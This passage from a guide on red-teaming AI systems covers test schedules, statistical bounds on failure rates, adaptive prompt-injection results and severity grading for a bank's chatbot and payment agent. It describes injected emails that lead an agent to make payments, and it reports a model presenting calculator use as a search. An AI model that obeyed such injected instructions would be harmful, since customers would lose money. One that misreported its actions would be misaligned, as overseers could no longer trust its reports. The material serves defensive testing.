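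With so many triggers, the bank can't repeat the whole test each time. C's developers might edit its system prompt every week, which is too often for a 20-day test. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment when the institution can show which parts of the system a change doesn't affect. After a prompt edit, the bank could rerun its automated payment attacks overnight. A new tool needs human testers, because the existing attacks were written before it was added.

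Triggers also depend on somebody noticing the change. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, and the bank would go on relying on tests of the old version. The bank should lock the model version where the supplier allows it, and require the supplier by contract to give notice of model changes.

Some software can enforce recency automatically. Confident AI's *Pre-deployment Red Teaming Controls*, documentation for a commercial testing platform, describes a gate that blocks a deployment without a qualifying assessment. The customer can require that the assessment finished within the last 7, 14, 30 or 90 days. It can also require a particular model and attack configuration, which may matter more than the age, because even a day-old test is of little use if someone has since replaced the model. Alternatively, the gate can use the latest assessment that the security team has marked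 official, with no set age limit. A recent date doesn't show how hard testers attacked the system, so the bank would still have to set minimum depths for the tests the gate accepts.

### How long a new flaw goes unseen

Deep tests and frequent tests require the same staff. The bank can compare schedules by calculating how long a new flaw would go undetected under each. Suppose that the bank tests every T days, that a flaw appears at a random moment between tests, and that each test finds the flaw with probability d, even if earlier tests missed it.

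On average the flaw appears halfway between two tests, so it waits T/2 days for the next one. Each time a test misses it, it waits another T days. The probability of exactly k misses before a success is (1 − d)^k × d, which makes the average number of misses (1 − d)/d. Adding the two waits gives:

mean time unseen = T/2 + T(1 − d)/d

A deep quarterly test that finds 80% of flaws has T = 91 and d = 0.8, so the mean time to find a flaw is 45.5 + 22.75, or about 68 days. A light weekly test that finds only 20% has T = 7 and d = 0.2, so the mean is 3.5 + 28, or about 32 days. The light test finds flaws sooner on average, even though it misses 80% of them each time. Thirteen light tests in a quarter would together find about 95% of the flaws present at the start, compared with 80% for the single deep test.

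This result assumes that every test has a fresh chance of finding the flaw, which is mostly untrue if the bank runs the same 200 prompts each week. Repeating a prompt helps a little if it succeeds only occasionally, since it may fail one week and work the next. But if none of the 200 prompts can expose a flaw, the test will miss it every week. Suppose the prompts can expose one flaw in five. The bank finds those flaws within days and never finds the rest, so the mean of 32 days is wrong and no finite figure can replace it.

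Replacing the prompts once a quarter can still leave a flaw undetected for months. Suppose that each new set has an independent one-in-five chance of exposing a given flaw. The current set is run within a week of the flaw appearing, but if it can't expose the flaw, there is no further chance of detection until the next set arrives. The mean time to detection is about 330 days, ten times the original figure, even though the bank still tests every week. OWASP advises testers to rerun attacks regularly and to reconsider their selection as the state of the art evolves, so a weekly test without new attacks follows only half of that advice.

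A fixed set of tests is still worth running alongside the quarterly deep test because it can catch an old flaw that an update has brought back. If it also exposes one new flaw in five within days, and the deep test finds 80% of the others each time, the mean time to find a new flaw falls from 68 days to about 55.

Testing before a change goes live shortens the delay more. If a change introduces a flaw, running the deep test before release removes the average wait of T/2 until the next scheduled test. The mean delay drops from 68 days to about 23, and four in five flaws never reach customers.

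These figures are useful for comparing schedules but not for prediction, because nobody knows d for undiscovered flaws. The bank could estimate d by planting known flaws in a copy of C and counting how many the testers find, but the flaws a thief would find may well be harder to spot than any its own staff would plant. The value of d hardly matters for DORA's three-yearly tests. Even if they found every flaw, one that appeared at a random time would go unseen for 18 months on average, so a bank has to treat these tests as an addition to its regular testing.

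### A schedule for the three systems

The table gives one possible schedule for the bank. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any standard.

| | System A (low tier) | System B (medium tier) | System C (high tier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a deep test | 50 attacks, 10 runs each | 200 attacks, 25 runs each | 400 attacks, 50 runs each |
| Expert time | One tester for 2 days | One tester for 10 days | Two testers for 20 days |
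| Access | A staff account and the document index | Chat window, system prompt and logs, with filters on and then off | The same for email, plus direct requests to the payment server |
| Method | Mostly automated | Automated attacks and long human conversations | Human attacks with automated variants |
| Outside testers | None | One deep test in two | Before launch, then one deep test in four |
| Languages and modes | The bank's working language, in documents | Every customer language and one that the model knows poorly | The same, plus attachments and images |
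| Deep test | Before launch, then yearly | Before launch, then every six months | Before launch, then every three months |
| Light automated test | Monthly | Weekly, with some new attacks | Weekly, with some new attacks |
| After a prompt edit | Light test | Light test | Light test and all payment attacks |
| After a new model, tool, data source or user group | Review the tier and test the changed part | Review the tier and run a deep test before release | Review the tier and run a deep test before release |

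In an ordinary year, A would need 2 tester-days of deep testing, B 20 and C 160. Not counting extra tests after changes, C would take nearly nine-tenths of the total, which is roughly how the tiers are meant to concentrate testing.

The schedule also shows how much testing a new permission adds. Once B can change phone numbers, it belongs in the high tier, and if it then gets the same treatment as C, its deep testing rises from 20 tester-days a year to 160. Given that increase, B's product team might decide that customers can keep updating their numbers without B.

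### Signs that the depth exists only on paper

Testing can still be shallow even when the plan specifies all of this. One warning sign is a report that gives a large total of attempts but not the number of distinct attacks. Another is a "20-day test" for which the testers' timesheets show three days of work, perhaps because they spent the rest waiting for a login. The bank can also check C's payment log. If the log has no failed or forged requests from the test period, nobody attacked the payment server, even if the plan gave testers access to it.

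The scope statement deserves a close look. The AI Council Toolkit's template suggests third-party dependencies as another possible exclusion, but if an outside company processes C's payments, this could remove the most dangerous part of the system from the test. An empty list of untested areas is also suspicious, because even 20 days isn't enough to try everything.

When weekly tests return the same perfect score for months, the attacks have usually stopped changing. The bank can confirm this by asking when someone last added an attack and where it came from.

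Transcripts are the hardest part of the record to fake. Under the EU code, a developer's report to the regulator must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The bank could do the same for C and have someone outside the red team draw the samples. If the plan lists six languages and every transcript is in English, or if a "human-led" test consists of hundreds of near-identical prompts sent a second apart, C hasn't had the test its tier requires.

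## Working out what the tests can rule out

Suppose system C gets all the testing its tier requires and the testers report no critical findings. C may have no critical weakness, or the testers may have missed one. The result depends on the search as well as the system, so the bank has to work out what a search of that size would probably have caught.

### What a clean run leaves open

In the simplest case, testers repeat a trial n times. Each trial has the same probability p of making the system fail, and no trial affects another. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. By convention, testers dismiss any value of p that would have given them such luck less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't dismiss is the one for which

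(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 clean trials this comes to 0.99%, so the system may still fail about once in 100 uses.

The bound is roughly 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−np) equals 0.05 when np is 2.996. This approximation works well from about 30 trials upwards, but for ten trials it gives 30% when the exact answer is 26%. It applies only if there were no failures. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

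The "95% confidence" attached to this bound means that a system with a failure rate above 1% would get through 300 trials without a failure less than one time in 20. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%. A bank that tests dozens of systems should expect a few with rates above 1% to pass by chance.

The bank's schedule gives C 400 attacks with 50 runs each, or 20,000 attempts. If all of them are clean, the bank can say with 95% confidence that none of the 400 attacks works more than 5.8% of the time, which is the bound for 50 trials. For attacks that nobody tried, the bank has to count each of the 400 once, because 50 runs of one email mostly show how C handles that email. Even if the testers had drawn the 400 at random from all possible attacks, 0.75% of those attacks (3 divided by 400) could still work every time. Dividing 3 by all 20,000 attempts would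 give 0.015% and understate that bound by a factor of 50.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

The same reasoning shows, before a test starts, whether it is big enough. A failure with probability p appears at least once in n trials with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Trials | Failure rate still possible after a clean run | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Chance of seeing a 1-in-a-million failure |
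|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | almost 100% | 95% |

A test of 300 trials will miss a 1-in-1,000 failure about three times in four. Almost any test a bank could afford would miss a one-in-a-million failure, yet in a product with ten million uses a day, that failure would happen ten times a day on average. If C reads 20,000 emails a day, it would happen about once every 50 days. Whether the bank can accept that depends on how much damage one failure would do.

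These formulas assume that the trials resemble real use, and red-team prompts don't. An OpenAI method comes closer by taking past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, deleting the old model's last reply and having the new model write another. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It adds that a million samples are unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. By the formula above, the chance is about 10%.

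A large and realistic sample can still mislead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared the method's forecasts with what happened after release. Across several models, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But they forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator and present this as a search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and live environments. The bank runs the same risk when it tests C on a copy.

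### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A tester who can't run three million trials may be able to get more information out of each prompt. A prompt the model refused once may still work one time in 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this rate the prompt's elicitation probability. In the main experiments, they calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer, which takes far less computation than asking thousands of times.

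They then look at how the danger of the worst prompt grows with the size of the pool, since the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts is usually more dangerous than the most dangerous of 100. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. These scores lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They extend the line to make a forecast for a pool far larger than the one they tested.

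To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small sets of requests to predict the results for larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A tenfold error is still large, since it could be the difference between one theft a month and ten. But a forecast that C will probably fail within its first 100,000 emails is more useful than a test of 900 emails that finds no failures.

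Small probabilities also add up. If n people each send one prompt, and prompt i succeeds with probability p_i, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

If 10,000 prompts each work one time in 10,000, trying each of them once gives a 63% chance that at least one works, although a tester who tried only one would almost certainly see a refusal.

More recent methods make rare failures easier to observe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model so that it misbehaves more often, sampling from the altered version, and correcting the result to estimate the original's rate. The method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, there would be about a 5% chance of finding even one such failure in 500 tries. The method requires access to the model's internals, so the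 bank could use it only if its supplier cooperated.

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only prompts and replies. It moves step by step towards more extreme behaviour and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. The paper applies it to very long and repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The probabilities refer to an artificial stream of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say not to read them as rates in real use. They also point out that a normal red team can't supply such a probability, because it concentrates on prompts that are likely to work and so learns how a model fails but loses track of how common those prompts are.

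### Attackers do not choose at random

These estimates all assume that inputs after release will resemble the test inputs. That may be roughly true of inputs from ordinary customers, but it won't be true of a thief's. Suppose that C obeys just one in every 100,000 possible wordings of a fraudulent email, and obeys it every time. Testers who try 300 random wordings have a 0.3% chance of finding one that works. A thief who finds one can send it to every customer and succeed every time, even though the average success rate over all wordings is only 1 in 100,000.

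Researchers call an attack static if its wording is fixed in advance, and adaptive if the attacker revises it after seeing how the system responds. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They used automated search, trained attacking models, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that add warnings or reminders to the model's prompt had let through as few as 1% of the static attacks. An automated adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time.

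Some gaps between static and adaptive results may be smaller than they look. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports defences with low attack success rates under static attack and rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack. But the static figure covers 420 cases, while the adaptive one comes from a "vulnerable subset" of 40, so some of the difference may come from the choice of cases.

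Google DeepMind ran a cleaner comparison in which only the attacker changed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools and an attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes, tries to make it call an unrelated tool. With three weaker Gemini models as attackers, Gemini 4 Argon held out for 150 tries in all 100 scenarios, though the paper elsewhere gives 99.1% for one of the three. When Argon itself was the attacker, the defending Argon held out in 87 scenarios at the same limit and in 66 when the limit was 320 tries.

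A tester who had seen only the first result could have applied the 3/n rule to 100 clean scenarios and concluded that attackers could break at most 3% of such scenarios. That would have been correct for those attackers, but the stronger one broke 13% in the same number of tries and 34% in about twice as many. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the defences outside the model, so a finished product might do better. Even so, the bound would apply only to the attacker tested, and the next model release may bring a stronger one.

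A clean test result deserves more trust when the defence's design helps explain it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences. It eventually beat every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user could see it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The 3/n rule would put the leak rate below 0.02%, but that rule assumes random, independent attempts, and the attacker based later attempts on earlier ones. The filter's design is a better reason for confidence, because fooling the model isn't enough to get past it.

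### What public competitions have measured

Competitions attract far more human attackers than a company could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The competition had 44 scenarios with simulated tools, such as a shopping assistant and a medical records system. An automatic judge scored each entry, and human experts heard appeals. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 got an agent to break its rules.

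The competition produced several quite different success rates:

| What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Successes among all attempts | about 3.4% |
| Successes per session, on average | 12.7% |
| The same, for instructions hidden in material the agent read | 27.1% |
| Target behaviours that a model showed after one query from a selected set of strong attacks | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
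| The same, after ten queries | close to 100% for most models |
| Target behaviours that attackers drew out of every model during the competition | 100% |

All of these figures are correct, so a supplier could truthfully quote 3.4% and a critic 100%. The 27.1% is the most relevant to C because C's attackers would hide instructions in emails. But it is an average over models and scenarios that the bank doesn't use.

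*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. This time, most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user, so an attack didn't count as a success if the agent made a forbidden payment and then mentioned it. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, attackers got Claude Opus 4.5 to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful tasks at least once.

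Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model. The curves should have flattened if participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses. But steady growth doesn't prove that they kept finding new ones, because they could reuse a trick once they had found it. Dziemian and colleagues also reran attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. A thief can therefore develop an attack on someone else's system and then use it against the bank, so the first attempt in C's logs may be one that works.

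Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real deployments. The participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages real attackers often lack. They could also spend more effort on some models and tasks than on others.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

Suppose one supplier reports an attack success rate of 2% to the bank and another reports 6%. The first supplier's system may not be safer, because such figures often measure different things, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Tests can differ in what the attackers were trying to achieve, how many tries they had at each goal, and who or what judged success.

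The number of tries can greatly change a jailbreak's measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that compared two jailbreaking methods on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each harmful request and needed only one success, while the second had one try. If a request works 1% of the time, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. In their own experiment, they sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, most of the sophisticated jailbreaks tested had success rates below 60% on that model, although the study used a different judge.

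*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures reliability, so it counts an attack as successful only if every attempt works. Over ten tries, an attack that works half the time would score 99.9% if one success is enough and 0.1% if all ten must succeed. For C, one success is enough, because the thief keeps the money from the attempt that worked.

Allowing more tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks by success rate, according to *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). For example, one attack might always work on 30% of accounts and never on the rest, while another works 5% of the time on every account. With one try per account, the first succeeds six times as often. After 50 tries, the first has still reached only 30% of accounts, while the second has reached 92%. A bank that fixed only the attack with the higher one-try rate would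 still be exposed to the one that reaches more accounts over 50 tries.

The goals can be just as inconsistent. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test. They judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answered all ten would have had a 100% attack success rate, even though nine of the answers would not clearly have broken the policy.

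Judges make mistakes too, and not equally often on every system. The expected result of a test is

measured rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of safe replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In one example, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, perhaps because one gives longer answers.

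A judge that misses failures also weakens the zero-failure bound. If it catches only 80% of them, the bank has to divide the bound by 0.8, so 300 clean trials rule out only failure rates above 1.25%. This matters more for B, whose replies are harder to score than C's payments.

The bank can compare the two suppliers' models fairly by running both itself, inside C, with the same goals, the same number of tries and a judge whose errors it has checked on each model. Adaptive attackers should get the same budget against both models, even though they'll send different attacks to each. Comparing the percentages in the suppliers' reports takes less work but may well lead the bank to pick the wrong model.

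### What a tester may write

Williams and colleagues offer a good model for wording a clean result. Before checking the data, they registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The prediction specifies the behaviour, the traffic and the threshold, so somebody could prove it wrong. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim at that level would take about 100,000 clean conversations, assuming the audit missed nothing.

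After a clean test of C, the bank's testers could write something like this (the details are invented):

> Two testers spent 20 days attacking build 41 of system C, with its filters on and with access to its system prompt and logs. They sent 400 different emails, 50 times each. The payment log shows no unauthorised transfer. At 95% confidence, none of these emails succeeds more than 5.8% of the time under the same conditions. The test gives no failure rate for other attacks. The testers did not try instructions hidden in audio attachments.

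At the 5.8% limit, a thief who sent such an email to 10,000 customers could collect from 580 of them, for a total of up to $290,000. The testers could then choose the dozen emails that came closest to working and run each one 3,000 times. If those runs were also clean, the limit for those 12 would fall to 0.1%.

If the testers used an adaptive attacker, they should name the model that powered it and give the number of tries, as in "held out for 150 tries in all 100 scenarios". They shouldn't attach a 3/n bound to that result as though it covered every attacker. They also shouldn't write that C "is secure against prompt injection" or "has no critical vulnerabilities", because no number of clean trials could support either claim. They may write "no critical findings" if the description of the search stays next to it when someone copies the result into the release papers.

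## Grading a finding by severity

Whether a test ends with "no critical findings" depends on the grader as well as the testers. At one time, whoever reported a security flaw at Microsoft scored it from 1 to 10 on damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then took the average. Microsoft called this method DREAD.

Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, uses an invented example to show what could go wrong with scoring severity. A developer, Doug, and a tester, Tina, each score the same flaw in a website's administration page.

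| Measure | Doug's score | Tina's score |
|---|---|---|
| Damage potential | 5 | 10 |
| Reproducibility | 10 | 10 |
| Exploitability | 2 | 10 |
| Affected users | 1 | 10 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 3.8 | 10.0 |

Tina and Doug's scores differ partly because they know different things. Tina has heard of tools that automate this kind of attack, while Doug assumes it would take an expert a long time. They also interpret one of the measures differently, because few people use the page but those who do are administrators. Doug scores damage potential 5 and Tina scores it 10, though both give the same reason, that an attacker could read and alter the product's database. Studying the flaw further wouldn't settle that difference, because the scale doesn't define a 5.

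If Tina reports the flaw first, the team fixes it before release, but if Doug does, there is a good chance the product ships with it. Sullivan made up both sets of scores, so they don't measure how much real graders differ. But the team behind Microsoft's secure development process concluded that it couldn't rely on DREAD and replaced it with the bug bar.

### Looking the grade up in a table

A bug bar is a fixed table that the grader uses to look up a flaw's severity from its effect. Microsoft's version starts with six kinds of effect, such as information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unavailable) and elevation of privilege (gaining more rights than the system should allow). The grader then records whether the flaw is in a user's software or on a server, who could exploit it, and how long the effect would last. The table grades the flaw as Critical, Important, Moderate or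 Low. For example, a flaw that lets an attacker remotely run their own code on a server is Critical if they can do it without logging in, and Important if they have to log in first.

Under this system, Doug and Tina could still disagree about whether an attacker has to log in, but they could find out by trying.

Sullivan also shows how to build the table into bug-tracking software. The grader enters the effect and scope, and the software fills in the severity. The team can raise the final grade if it has a reason to, but can't lower it. He argues that teams may fairly consider how close the release date is and how much retesting a repair would need when they decide about ordinary bugs, but should not consider either when they decide about security flaws.

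A bug bar makes grades consistent, but the grades will still be wrong if its rows are wrong. In the 2010 sample, only elevation of privilege can be Critical, so a flaw that lets an attacker read information from anywhere on a server is graded Important at most. A bank whose servers hold its customers' financial records would probably want a higher grade for that flaw. It would also need rows for threats that nobody was worrying about in 2010, such as an email containing instructions to a payment agent.

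### Microsoft's and Red Hat's tables for AI

Microsoft now publishes a separate table, *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*. These are some of its grades:

| What an attacker can do | Grade |
|---|---|
| Use prompt injection to take another user's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf, with no click by anyone | Critical |
| Do the same, but only if a user clicks at least once | Important |
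| Copy a confidential model by studying its answers | Critical |
| Extract confidential text that other users typed | Important |
| Reconstruct confidential records from the training data | Important |
| Work out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Extract the system prompt | Not a vulnerability |

The finding in system C is Critical under the table's top row because the payment went through without a click from the customer or any employee. The attack success rate, which was 6 in 50, is not one of that row's criteria, but Microsoft treats the table as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

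The bank should define what counts as a click, because a finding's grade can depend on it. Suppose C's developers make customers confirm each payment to a new payee, and thieves learn to talk some customers into confirming. The weakness would then need a click, so it would fall to Important and no longer block the release. The lower grade is reasonable if customers see the payee and the amount before confirming. If they tap "OK" on a notice that only says "C has a task for you", the click doesn't protect them and shouldn't lower the grade.

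Some findings fit two rows. If a stranger gets system B to repeat what another customer typed, a grader could call it prompt injection, which is Critical, or input extraction, which is Important. The bank can avoid arguing over the category by always using the higher grade.

Red Hat, a software company, has a similar table for the AI models it supplies. Its top two grades also depend on whether the attack needs a user to do something, and a Critical flaw must be easy to exploit as well. Red Hat gives a Moderate grade to flaws that could make a model unavailable and a Low grade to flaws that let someone corrupt it through further training. It doesn't change a grade when somebody publishes a working exploit, because the grade reflects the flaw rather than the current level of threat. This keeps grades stable, but the bank would need a separate way to mark a flaw as urgent.

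Neither company grades the severity of harmful content. Microsoft only classes a report of such content as in or out of scope for investigation. Red Hat doesn't count "AI safety issues" as security vulnerabilities if they leave the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability intact. This may work well for deciding which team handles a report. But if the bank copied either table and then applied the rule against unresolved critical findings, it could release B knowing that the chatbot would explain how to make nerve gas, because that finding would have no grade.

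### Scoring an agent's weaknesses with AIVSS

The most common way to score conventional security flaws is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database publishes CVSS base scores for almost all known flaws. A base score reflects only a flaw's innate characteristics, not how much harm it could do to a particular organisation.

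OWASP argues that the same flaw becomes more dangerous inside an agent. A flaw in a reporting tool might let an attacker reach the database behind it, but an agent with the same flaw might also read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. OWASP's AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents, therefore starts from a CVSS score and adds to it according to what the agent can do. The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The security vendor Spektion still listed that as the current version in mid-2026.

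The calculation has two steps:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (Factor_Sum / 10) × ThM

score = (CVSS + AARS) × Mitigation_Factor

AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the amount added to the CVSS score because the system is an agent, and it fills part of the gap between that score and 10. Factor_Sum is the total for ten characteristics of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. ThM, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. A red-team finding includes a working demonstration, so it should get at least 0.97. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

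Suppose that the bank's finding in C has a CVSS score of 6.5, and that the bank scores C's ten factors like this:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | Pays up to $500 without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | Can make payments, but within a limit |
| Natural language | 1.0 | Text in an email can lead directly to a payment |
| Context | 0.5 | Acts on a narrow set of information |
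| Unpredictability | 1.0 | The same email works on some runs and fails on others |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show what C did but only partly why |
| Memory | 0.5 | Remembers only the current session |
| Identity | 1.0 | Acts for one customer after another |
| Other agents | 0.0 | Works alone |
| Self-modification | 0.0 | Can't change its own code or settings |
| **Total** | **6.0** | |

The agent's characteristics then add 3.5 × 0.6 × 0.97, or 2.04 points, which brings the score to 8.54 before mitigation. AIVSS rates 9.0 and above as Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, and anything lower as Low.

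| Safeguards | Mitigation factor | Score for C's finding | Highest score any finding can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or none | 1.00 | 8.5 (High) | 10.0 (Critical) |
| Partial | 0.83 | 7.1 (High) | 8.3 (High) |
| Strong | 0.67 | 5.7 (Medium) | 6.7 (Medium) |

The theft is Critical under Microsoft's table but High at most under AIVSS. A rule that blocks only critical findings would therefore stop the bank from launching C if it used Microsoft's table, but not if it used AIVSS.

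One reason for the difference is that AIVSS weights all ten characteristics equally, whatever the attack. C loses two possible points because it doesn't work with other agents and can't rewrite its own code, but a thief doesn't need it to do either to steal $400 from the customer.

Small judgements can also change the grade. If a second grader scored three of C's factors half a point higher, the total would be 7.5 and the unmitigated finding would reach 9.0, which is Critical. Raising the CVSS score from 6.5 to 7.5 would have the same effect. OWASP defines each factor in writing, so graders have more guidance than Doug and Tina had, but they still have to make judgements such as whether C's logs are "partial" or its decisions untraceable.

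OWASP warns against reading too much into the decimals, so 9.4 and 9.7 should count as equal. It also advises against averaging the scores of several findings. Both warnings apply because the scores are rankings, and the distances between them have no fixed meaning. But the formula itself effectively averages ten factor scores, which are also rankings.

### How mitigation hides a critical finding

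The last column of the table matters most for a release rule. Partial mitigation lowers the maximum score from 10 to 8.3, so no finding can be rated Critical. Strong mitigation lowers it to 6.7, which also rules out High.

OWASP's scoring can give odd results. In one of its own examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water. OWASP scores this 9.2 (Critical) with no mitigation. The same event would score 7.6 with partial mitigation and 6.1 (Medium) with strong mitigation.

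Partial mitigation is easy to claim because OWASP's definition includes safeguards that are incomplete, unreliable, or untested against realistic attacks. C's developers could add a filter the day before launch and, without testing it, lower every finding in C to High or below. But OWASP also says graders should assume weak or no mitigation unless they can demonstrate effective, validated safeguards, and a bank that follows this instruction wouldn't count the new filter.

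There is a reasonable case for lowering a score when a safeguard works, and OWASP calls the 0.67 figure provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards perform. But the multiplier makes little sense for a finding from a test of the finished system. If C's filter was on when 6 of the 50 emails got through, the test result already includes whatever protection the filter gives. Multiplying the score by 0.83 would count the filter again, as though it had stopped the attack.

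The bank should therefore use a mitigation factor of 1.00 for anything that testers achieved with the safeguards on. If testers found a weakness with the safeguards off, they can repeat the test with them on, which gives the bank more information than a multiplier would.

AIVSS is more useful for deciding what to repair. OWASP gives the example of a flaw whose CVSS score of 2.1 rises to 7.1 once the agent's characteristics are included. Since most of that score comes from what the agent can do, OWASP recommends restricting its tools, memory or autonomy before working on the underlying flaw. The breakdown of factors could similarly help C's developers decide what to repair first, even if the bank takes its official grade from a bug bar.

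### Grading harmful content

If B insults a customer, no data leaks and no money moves, so CVSS has nothing to score. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, written for the bug bounty platform Intigriti, recommends CVSS for security findings and a separate table for harmful content, which each client bases on its own worst cases. She notes that hateful language in marketing for a children's book would damage a company far more than the same words on an internal page. Intigriti sells help with such tables, but her argument holds regardless. A bank and a games company could have good reasons to grade the same fault in the same model differently.

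For content that could help someone commit a crime, the most detailed public proposal comes from the AI developer Anthropic. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the company first proposed it on 30 June 2026, when it announced the return of its model Claude Fable 5 after a suspension. Anthropic's draft grades jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It adds up scores on four questions:

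- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total gives a minimum level. As with Microsoft's bug bar, graders may raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another open finding.

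The first question is how much uplift, or extra help, the model gives someone. Asking it keeps graders from overreacting to information that anyone can look up. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have helped attackers a great deal. The same behaviour today has zero severity because every scanner already detects the flaw, so the model gives attackers no extra help.

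A content grade can therefore go out of date, so the bank should record what it compared the answer with, and when. Comparing models with each other is also risky, because two suppliers can each excuse a harmful answer on the grounds that the other's chatbot gives it too. Both can then grade it low, and neither has to fix it. Comparing the answer with search engine results or a textbook reduces this risk.

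The industry is working towards a shared scale. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a proposal to grade jailbreaks by the capabilities they add, their scope, and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, *Explained*). Kumari describes the framework as a common method for judging attempts to get past models' cybersecurity safeguards, so a bank would have to adapt it for other kinds of harm.

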